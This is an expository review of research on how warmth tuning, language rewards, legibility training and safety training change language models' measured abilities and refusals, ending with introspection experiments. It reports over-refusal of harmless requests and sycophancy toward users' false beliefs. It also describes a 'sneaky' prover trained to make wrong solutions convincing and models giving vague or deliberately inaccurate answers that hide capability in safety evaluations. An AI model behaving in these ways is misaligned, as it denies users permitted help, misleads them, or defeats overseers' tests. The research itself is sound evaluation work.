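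The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and two of their three models had only 8 billion parameters. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and the only model in their study whose MMLU score fell was the smallest. Small models may forget more when developers fine-tune them on a large amount of chat. Shi and colleagues also gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, where a warm manner has less room to alter the answer. Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected a decline, because the untrained Llama already resisted the user's view in only 3.7% of cases.

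Their next experiment fits the idea that warmth changes what a model will say. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples from sources similar to the tests, again with warm replies. Scores fell by at most 4 points on GSM8K and 2 on TruthfulQA. On the honesty part of MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with the beliefs it otherwise reports, scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers varied the tone by subject, using firm replies for users who sought agreement and warm ones for emotional support, all three models scored higher on this test than their uniformly warm versions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the test has only 125 items and its results are erratic. Qwen3's score, for example, rose by 34 points after the warm ShareGPT training.

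A developer can also ask for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by giving three of their models the warmth instructions in a system prompt. Accuracy usually fell less than after training, and the drop varied more between models and tasks, but it reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B when users stated false beliefs. Because a prompt does not change a model's parameters, the models could still give the correct answers but were less likely to do so.

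Shi and colleagues found that the wording of prompts for warmth can greatly affect accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0% under a prompt that asked for warmth everywhere. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts they tried. The prompt for warmth everywhere raised Llama 8B's score on GSM8K from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because its detailed instructions also helped the model reason in steps. If a prompt about tone can add 25 points, the original 39% was an underestimate of what Llama could do.

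### Keeping the reasoning in one language

Training for readability can reduce accuracy even when friendliness isn't a goal. For example, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. The reward equalled the share of words in the target language, so a chain of reasoning with 90 such words out of 100 would earn 0.9. The team added this to the reward for a correct answer.

The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that had learned from R1's outputs, with and without the language-consistency reward. The model increasingly mixed languages during training unless it received the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward made the output more readable, left mathematics scores comparable and made coding scores slightly worse. The team didn't test whether the coding ability returned once the model was free to mix languages again, so the ability to solve the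 missed problems could be hidden, lost or never learned. The full-sized R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, slightly more than R1-Zero did. R1 also had other kinds of training, but the language reward did not prevent a strong result.

Two studies have directly tested whether mixing languages helps, and their results seem to disagree. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500 in Chinese. The model switched between Chinese and English in 77.4% of its answers. When they blocked English tokens so that it had to reason entirely in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems.

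Some switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is a single token for this model and has one meaning in mathematics, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous. Other switches occurred when the model was stuck, and often it still failed to solve the problem. But on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. The team trained a small network to predict which switches would help and used it to block or force them. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam questions.

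Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that restricting the script a model reasons in can raise accuracy by much more. They gave three R1-distilled models logic puzzles in six languages, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. They restricted the models' reasoning, but not their final answers, to one script, such as Latin letters or Chinese characters. For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, reasoning in Latin letters or Chinese characters gave higher accuracy than unrestricted reasoning, and reasoning in the puzzle's own script gave the lowest. In Hindi, Latin letters improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms.

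Restricting QwQ to Chinese keeps it from using English terms that it uses well, whereas restricting a model to Latin letters on a Hindi puzzle moves it towards a script that it has probably seen far more often in training. Wang and colleagues found that as the model worked on Hindi puzzles, its intermediate layers mostly favoured tokens in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. In both studies, the models did better in the language or script that suited them for the task.

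The results for Chinese prompts come closest to a real disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that their models did about as well when limited to Chinese characters as when unrestricted. But these models seldom left Chinese when the prompt was in Chinese, so the restriction changed little, whereas QwQ mixed languages in most of its answers. The tasks also differed, and a puzzle about liars requires few technical terms. Restricting the script is also looser than restricting the language, because a model given a French puzzle and limited to Latin letters can still reason in English.

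These restrictions apply while the model writes and don't change its parameters, so both studies show abilities that the models have but don't display under some conditions. QwQ could still solve the extra problems once the block on English was removed, and the distilled models could solve many Hindi puzzles that they failed under ordinary conditions. The Hindi failures probably come from the balance of languages in the training data, and style tuning may have nothing to do with them. Li and colleagues also warn that blocking tokens may itself disrupt a model's reasoning, which would make mixing languages look more beneficial than it is.

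Their comparison of model versions suggests that preference training may reduce language mixing. On Chinese problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages in 14.8% of its answers and its assistant version in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reached the 77.4% mentioned above. The researchers suggest that raters and demonstration writers favour text in one language, while a reward for correct answers lets the model use whatever mix of languages works. The DeepSeek models fit this explanation less well. In the researchers' tests, R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of answers and R1 in 27.1%, the opposite of the pattern expected from DeepSeek's account. The researchers think this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token, while DeepSeek sampled.

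### Solutions that people can check

A reader who can't follow a correct solution has no good way to tell it from a wrong one. This matters less where a proof checker or test suite exists, but most users have neither. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time but writes text nobody can follow, and another is right 60% of the time but writes so clearly that readers catch every mistake. Users of the first model get more correct answers but can't tell which they are, while users of the second know which answers to keep and which to redo. A developer might reasonably prefer the second model for anything important.

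*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) studied the trade-off between readability and accuracy at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family. The researchers first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one answer. Later its text became largely unintelligible, though its final answers stayed correct. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they were slower and less accurate on solutions the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before.

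The team's remedy was a game between two models. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger prover, about a thousand times the verifier's size in the main experiment, earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with wrong solutions when its role is "sneaky". After each round, the team trains a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong one that a similar model could invent.

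Over several rounds the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training. It was still less accurate than the model the team had trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

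Despite the tax, the helpful prover improved on its starting point. It gained less than it could have, but it did not lose an ability. In principle, someone could train for accuracy first and deal with readability afterwards. Kim and Lee did this with two models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The translator was rewarded for making correct solutions convincing, and penalized for making wrong ones convincing or for changing the solver's answer.

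Kim and Lee built the solver and translator from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and tested them on 1,024 school mathematics problems. The solver got 57.0% right, and accuracy barely changed after translation, at 56.9%. A single model trained in the older way, to be correct and convincing at once, reached only 22.3%, up from 9.6% before training. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the split, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of its low score. The translated solutions were shorter and more structured, but they were not tested with human readers, so it is unknown whether people judge them more accurately.

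DeepSeek made a similar separation in R1, where the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary that the user reads, to interfere less with the reasoning. The team also used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. With longer training on the helpfulness score, the score kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse.

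Separating solving from translating can hide how the model found its answer, because the translator may replace an unfamiliar method with a textbook one that gives the same result. The reader can then verify the answer but never sees the original method, which may have been the more interesting discovery. For example, if the solver used Erdős's counting argument to prove that there are infinitely many primes, a translator whose reward depends only on the conclusion and the verifier's approval could give the reader Euclid's proof instead.

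Clear writing can also make errors more persuasive. In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over successive rounds. The team warn that the pilot had design flaws. The risk is still plausible, because the sneaky prover was trained specifically to hide errors in convincing solutions. The warm models' mistakes were also easy to read, and a user who already believed the false claim had little reason to check them.

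## Safety training, refusals and the choice of which model version to test

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some questions, and an ordinary scoring program marks a refusal as a wrong answer even though the model never attempted the question. A low score can therefore reflect refusals as well as a lack of ability. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because refusals are common there and developers use low scores to argue that a release is safe.

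### What refusals do to a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions about hazardous biology. A model refuses 40 of them and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its raw score is 45%, and its score on the questions it answered is 75%. Without refusing, it would have scored between 45%, if it got all 40 refused questions wrong, and 85%, if it got them all right. With N questions, c correct answers and r refusals, the range runs from c/N to (c + r)/N, so its width is the refusal rate, r/N.

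Using 75% as the best estimate assumes that the refused questions are as easy for the model as the ones it answered. They may be harder, because safety training targets the questions closest to real harm, and these may require more specialised knowledge. If the test is multiple choice, the bottom of the range is probably too low. With four options per question, guessing would get about 10 of the 40 refused questions right and bring the total to 55%.

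Refusals can also make a ranking meaningless. Suppose a second model refuses only 5 questions and gets 50 of the other 95 right. Its raw score is higher than the first model's, 50% to 45%, but its score on answered questions is lower, 53% to 75%. Without refusals it would score between 50% and 55%, which is inside the first model's range, so the test doesn't show which model knows more biology.

This arithmetic assumes that the tester can recognise a refusal. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort replies to harmless requests into four groups: compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusal, and full refusal. The study accepted both kinds of compliance because it was measuring excessive refusal. Someone measuring ability has to check the compliant but unhelpful replies more closely, since a vague answer will count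 as a mistake even if the model could have answered correctly. If 5 of the 15 wrong answers in the biology example were vague answers to questions the model could have answered, the top of the range would rise from 85% to 90%. This error is harder to bound than the error from open refusals, because a vague answer can also come from a model that lacks the ability.

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusals lower scores on harmless tests too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that would not explain how to blow up a balloon. It replied that it couldn't provide information on anything that might cause harm, and recommended following safety guidelines when handling balloons. Researchers call this a false refusal, or over-refusal, and measure it with sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as XSTest and OKTest.

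The rate of false refusals depends heavily on the safety training. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several safety-training methods on 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They averaged the rate of false refusals over three test sets and the rate of safe responses over two sets of harmful requests.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
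|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| R1-Act | 49% | 79% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22% | 96% |

Safer versions mostly refused more harmless requests, but the last two rows show that training can change this trade-off. Adding harmless examples to the training, with a reward for recognising them as harmless and answering well, more than halved false refusals and lowered safety by about 3 points. The harmless examples came from the same source as one of the three test sets, which probably makes the result look better than it is. On XSTest, which had a different source, false refusals still fell from 42% to 10%.

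Kim and Kim tested whether the wording of safety training answers makes models refuse harmless requests. A typical safety answer begins with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety answers. Llama 3.1 8B properly answered 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest when the safety answers contained both the stock sentence and the explanation, and 71% when they contained only the explanation. For Mistral 7B, the figure rose from 49% to 75%.

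Dropping the stock sentence made the models slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. On AdvBench, another such set, it stayed at 2% for Llama and rose from 1% to 4% for Mistral.

The stock sentence seems to teach the model to react to single words. Kim and Kim added it only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. When they chose one of four other words instead, compliance with these requests stayed at 88% to 90%. Llama's compliance on XSTest also fell, from 71% to 44%, when every explanation in the safety data began with "Thank you for asking!" Any fixed opening, even a friendly one, appears to be enough for the model to learn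 to link risky words to a standard reply.

These changes in form left core abilities about the same on average. Across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, Llama averaged 54.1% with the stock sentence and explanation and 53.3% with the explanation alone, while Mistral averaged 47.1% and 47.7%. Scores on individual tests changed more. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, Llama scored 5.8 points lower with explanations alone and Mistral scored 4.3 points higher. Kim and Kim's result shows that a developer can reduce false refusals without an obvious loss of ability, but because they compared forms of safety training only with one another, it doesn't measure how safety training as a whole affected these models' abilities.

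The timing of safety measures may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that models complied with more harmless requests when developers introduced them earlier in pretraining.

### When the order of training changes the score

Developers also train models to say they don't know when they can't answer a question, instead of inventing an answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three assistant models both this training and safety refusal training, in both orders. The results for Llama 3 8B show how much the order can matter.

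| Measure | Before | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct | 62.9% | 61.8% | 46.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), correct | 65.5% | 66.6% | 35.3% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 63.1% | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 19.8% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| TriviaQA, refused | 17.2% | 30.5% | 49.5% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 26.4% | 15.2% | 74.8% |

The other two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, showed the same pattern. Their MMLU scores stayed within 2 points of the original when knowledge training came first, and fell by 8 and 11 points when safety training came first.

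The TriviaQA rows show the same pattern as the biology example, but with real data. Under the worse order, Llama's raw score fell by 21 points, yet its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 76% to 84%. Refusals rose by 32 points while correct answers fell by 21 and wrong ones by 11, so on balance about two thirds of the new refusals replaced correct answers. The model had known many of these answers before the training, but the results don't show whether it still knew them. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 42% to 92%, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have answered correctly.

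Son and colleagues report only accuracy for MMLU and GSM8K, so the drops could come from refusals, mistakes or both. They think safety training made the model broadly less willing to answer before knowledge training could make its refusals selective.

The separate effects of the two kinds of training suggest a somewhat different explanation. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests to 59.6% and cut its GSM8K score to 42.3%. Safety training alone lowered those refusals to 12.4%, because it also trained the model to answer harmless requests that sound risky. When safety training came first, Llama therefore finished with the training that made it refuse more. The MMLU scores fit this explanation less well, since Llama scored 65.5% after knowledge training alone but 46.6% after both. Son and colleagues compared the orders mainly to choose models for a study of what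 happens inside the network, and their results are weak evidence for a general rule about which training should come first.

That study suggests why one kind of refusal might affect the other. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist and one for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two prompts were similar requests that the model could properly answer. At each layer, the researchers averaged the difference in the network's internal activity between refused prompts and their answerable counterparts. This gave one direction for refusals based on ignorance and another for refusals based on safety. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

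A simple classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their counterparts also separated knowledge refusals from theirs with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. The two directions differed clearly only in the last layers, where the knowledge direction was associated with words about availability and the safety direction with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the model commits to refusing before it selects a reason. If so, a reply that the model doesn't know something may be a poor explanation of why it declined, and testers should count such replies as refusals until they have checked.

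### What safety training costs reasoning models

False refusals can't explain every fall in ability after safety training. Researchers who work on reasoning models call the loss of general performance a safety tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it by fine-tuning s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples. In one version of the training data, called DirectRefusal, every example had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other version, taken from the SafeChain dataset, had long chains of reasoning.

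Training on the short refusals cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on the long reasoning reduced accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. After the same SafeChain training, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model lost just 1 point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

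Later work found much smaller losses in some settings. The table gives average accuracy on each study's own reasoning and knowledge tests, so readers can compare the before and after scores within a row, but not scores from different studies.

| Source | Model | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Short fixed refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Long safety reasoning | 63.4% | 56.3% |
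| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Short fixed refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | The same refusals in the model's own words | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The most informative pair of rows comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They suspected that safety data hurts a model because it comes from another source, usually a model that reasons differently. They had the target model restate each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal in its own words, kept the original wherever the restatement failed a quality check, and trained the model on the result. Average accuracy after training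 was 30 points higher than with the original wording. On MATH500, accuracy was 81.4% before any safety training, 10.2% after training on the original wording, and 65.6% after training on the restated data.

The safety scores fell slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%. Since the two datasets teach the model to refuse the same requests, most of the damage must have come from how the examples teach it to refuse. Xie and colleagues also report that as few as ten examples were enough to get the model to refuse, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed to recognise a harmful request.

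The absolute scores should be read with some caution, because the tests cut off all reasoning and answers at 5,000 tokens, and a model that thinks at length may have reached that limit before it finished. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4%. If the limit cut s1.1-7B off, the tests understated its ability even before safety training, and some of the later changes in score may reflect how long it thought.

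Another way to lower the tax is to change less of the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used short refusals like Huang and colleagues' but trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. With r equal to 1, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, while full fine-tuning would train almost 17 million.

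On three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this was enough to reach about the same safety as full fine-tuning while keeping reasoning performance close to the original. Performance dropped slightly in places, such as on coding for the 14B model, and improved for the 7B model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing is a simple behaviour that needs only a small change, and that full fine-tuning disturbs much else in the model. The method worked less well on an ordinary assistant model, and they did not test it against deliberate attempts to get around refusals.

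Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step they worked out which change to the parameters would improve safety (g_s) and which would improve reasoning (g_r). When the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the safety change:

g_s′ = g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / |g_r|² ] · g_r

For example, if the safety change is (1, −1) and the reasoning change is (0, 1), the second component of the safety change would undo reasoning, so the formula removes it, leaving (1, 0). When the two changes don't conflict, the formula doesn't alter the safety change. The formula protects reasoning only approximately, because it treats the effect of each small step as linear.

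The formula accounts for only a small part of the good results. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500 and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on a coding test. Several other methods in the same comparison lowered that model's scores by only 2 to 6 points on average. The small changes in the last two rows of the table could also be due to chance, since one more correct answer on AIME, which has 30 problems, raises the five-test average by two thirds of a point.

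The effect of training on STAR-1 depends heavily on the starting model. It lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores by about 4 points in tests by Sun and colleagues, but lowered s1.1-7B's by 17 points in tests by Xie and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" brings, and says that remedies had so far still left a slight loss. The newer results suggest that "inevitably" is too strong. A large tax seems to come from crude methods, particularly full fine-tuning on a thousand near-identical refusals, and more careful methods can bring it close to zero on the benchmarks researchers usually check.

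Even a large drop in accuracy after safety training may not mean that the model has lost ability. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between a refusal, a hasty wrong answer and a real inability to solve a mathematics problem. A model trained on a thousand examples of very brief thinking may just have learned to think briefly. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count the refusals, check the length of the reasoning, and test whether other prompts or a little further training restore the scores.

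### Should testers use the base model?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed testing base models, which have not yet had safety training, for dangerous abilities as well as tuned ones. They point out that preference training rewards a model for not displaying an ability, which does not guarantee that the model loses it.

They give the example of a chess program that trainers reward for giving its opponents a hard game and punish for winning. The program would lose to everyone and earn a low rating. But to give players of every level a hard game, it would have to keep much of its knowledge of chess, and it might have to become stronger than all of them. Its rating would then hide an ability that training had improved. Testing the version from before the training would reveal some of the hidden skill but miss the improvement. Supporters of base-model tests admit that they have no good answer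 to this problem.

Critics reply that developers usually reward abilities rather than train them away, because customers want models that can write software and carry out long tasks. Supporters answer that the chess program is only meant to show what could happen. The two sides largely agree that a tuned model may well refuse or make little effort on subjects such as biological weapons and cybercrime.

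Sources disagree about whether testing a base model is a good way to find unfamiliar capabilities. A base model only continues text, so it may drift from the task or imitate a person who fails at it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran GPT-4's base model on tasks that took many steps, with software that let it act on its own outputs, and found that it did poorly. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI compared exam results from before and after preference training and found no significant difference on average, though the score on one calculus exam fell by 9 percentage points. These results are compatible because an exam question needs a short answer, which a base model can supply if the prompt shows it the format, whereas a long task requires it to keep following a goal.

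Both results concern a model from 2023, and the case against relying on base models has grown stronger since. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained most of its skill at competition mathematics from reinforcement learning, so anyone who tested only the base model would have missed that gain.

The critics therefore prefer a helpful-only model, trained to be useful but not to refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain that such a version may not exist unless the developer makes it on purpose. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so no earlier version has been trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Some supporters of base-model tests are uneasy about making a helpful-only version, and Bowen and colleagues note that its weights would be a prime target for theft.

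A helpful-only model also has different training from the released one, and could turn out weaker. Bowen and colleagues say it should do at least as well as the released version on subjects where neither refuses, which testers can check. If the helpful-only version scores 60% on ordinary programming and the released one 75%, a low score from the helpful-only version on a hacking test is poor evidence of what the released model can do.

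Base models still have a narrower use. If a base model succeeds at a task, the model had the ability before tuning, though a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacked the ability.

### Which versions developers test

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reviewed what developers had published by early 2025 and found that developers rarely tested models both with and without safety measures.

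| Developer or tester | Models | Versions tested for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | With and without safety measures |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5 | A "low-refusal" version only |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | With safety measures only |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | No safety tests in the model card |
| METR, UK AI Safety Institute | Several | Mostly with safety measures, through the developers' public interfaces |

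The labels were often imprecise. Anthropic did not say how often its "low-refusal" model still refused, and some of the models that Meta described as "without guardrails" in its cybersecurity tests kept refusing requests. In both cases, refusals could still have lowered the scores. At the time, the second draft of the European Union's AI code of practice asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without safety measures.

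According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document it published about the model's testing, Opus 4.8 is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's cybersecurity tests when it runs without safeguards. With safeguards, the two perform about the same, so a tester with access only to the protected versions would have concluded that the newer model had not improved on these tests.

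Anthropic also uses helpful-only versions to test whether a model could run an online influence campaign by itself. Its card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed, while the fully trained model refused. Both tests are needed to learn whether the model could run a campaign and how the released version responds to the request, because neither result can be inferred from the other. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 describes a similar test with a helpful-only version.

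According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. If Fable 5 does badly on a biology test, the cause may be its safeguards rather than a lack of ability, so it would be a mistake to assume that Mythos 5 would also do badly.

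Testers who use a helpful-only version still need to read what the model wrote. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from its tests for dangerous abilities, covering two partly trained versions of the model along with the final version and a helpful-only one. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, and signs that the model had considered any of these. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes this description from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The check covers vague and half-hearted answers, which a count of open refusals would miss. Anthropic calls it lightweight, and such a grader could easily overlook a wrong answer that a capable model had disguised as an honest mistake.

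### What a low score can support

A low score from the released version is good evidence that people who use it roughly as the testers did will get little help from it, whether it refuses dangerous requests or answers them uselessly. That is relevant to the decision when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls access to it. Bowen and colleagues call such a result a lower bound on the harm someone could do, because no test covers every way safeguards might fail.

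The same score can't show that the model lacks the ability, and some decisions depend on whether it does. A developer loses control over the safeguards by publishing the weights, and gives up part of that control by letting customers fine-tune the model. Theft of the weights would have a similar effect. Bowen and colleagues describe the implications of testing both versions.

| Version without safety measures | Released version | What the results support |
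|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Controlled access and open weights are both likely to be safe |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Controlled access may be safe with restrictions; open weights are not |
| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Stronger safeguards are needed before any release |

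The results in the first two rows are also lower bounds on what a model can do. Bowen and colleagues accept that tests can't always bring out a model's full capabilities. "No dangerous ability found" depends on how hard the testers tried, and a helpful-only model can perform below its ability because of a poor prompt, too little time or missing tools.

In the biology example, suppose the developer has decided that a score of 60% would call for extra protection. The released model's raw score of 45% is below that threshold, but its possible range of 45% to 85% includes it. The developer then gives all 100 questions to a helpful-only version that matches the released one on harmless biology. If this version answers every question and scores 52%, the developer can reasonably argue that the ability is below the threshold, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance. If it scores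 70%, the model has crossed the threshold, and the case for release depends entirely on the safeguards.

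## A detailed case: models that deny noticing changes to their own activity

Refusal training may also lead a model to deny abilities that it has. Assistants often say they have no thoughts or inner states to report, and for most claims of this kind nobody knows the right answer. Researchers do know it in a narrow case, where they alter a model's internal activity, ask whether it notices anything, and verify the reply against their record of the change. Few people would expect a language model to pass this test, so passing it is an unfamiliar behaviour. The ability is also one of the few that researchers have traced both through the stages of training and inside the network.

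### How researchers plant a concept

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, called its activations, which the layer updates and passes on. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used these numbers to plant concepts in Anthropic's Claude models. To get a pattern for text in capitals, he recorded a model's activations as it read a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activations for a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a question:

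v = a_concept − a_control

h′ = h + α · v

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, and α sets how strongly the pattern is added. Lindsey calls this concept injection. It is a form of steering, in which researchers add such a pattern to push a model towards a topic or behaviour.

The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, would do so on some trials, and wanted to know whether the model could tell. Detection means reporting an injected thought when there is one, and identification means naming the right concept. A false positive is a report of an injected thought when the researchers injected none. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, since a model that always answers yes will detect every injection.

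Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models Lindsey tested, both detected and identified the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected the capitals pattern, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought at the start of its reply, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the injection, and linked the thought to loudness or shouting. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed and that they may have embellished their reports. For example, Opus 4.1 also called the pattern "overly intense", a description nobody can check.

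Post-training affected the results. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and helpful-only versions trained from the same base models did better, so at least some of the low scores reflected reluctance.

### Preference training creates the ability

Outsiders can't repeat these tests on Claude, because they require access to the model's activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, used open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers injected 500 concepts, one at a time, and had another model judge the replies. Gemma detected a moderate share of the injections and gave no false positives under several wordings of the prompt. Detection held up even when the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model was therefore probably not claiming to notice a thought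 just as an excuse to mention the concept.

Gemma's base model, by contrast, reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not show whether a thought had been injected. At one of the strengths tested, the tuned model detected only 10.8% of injections but had no false positives. A tester who compared only detection rates would wrongly conclude that the base model was better at noticing injections.

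To find out which stage of training was responsible, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a version after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the false positive rate was still high and the model still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The version made after DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was the first with almost no false positives and a moderate detection rate. The team then trained the supervised version further in several ways on 5,000 preference pairs.

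| Further training of the supervised copy | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 points |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

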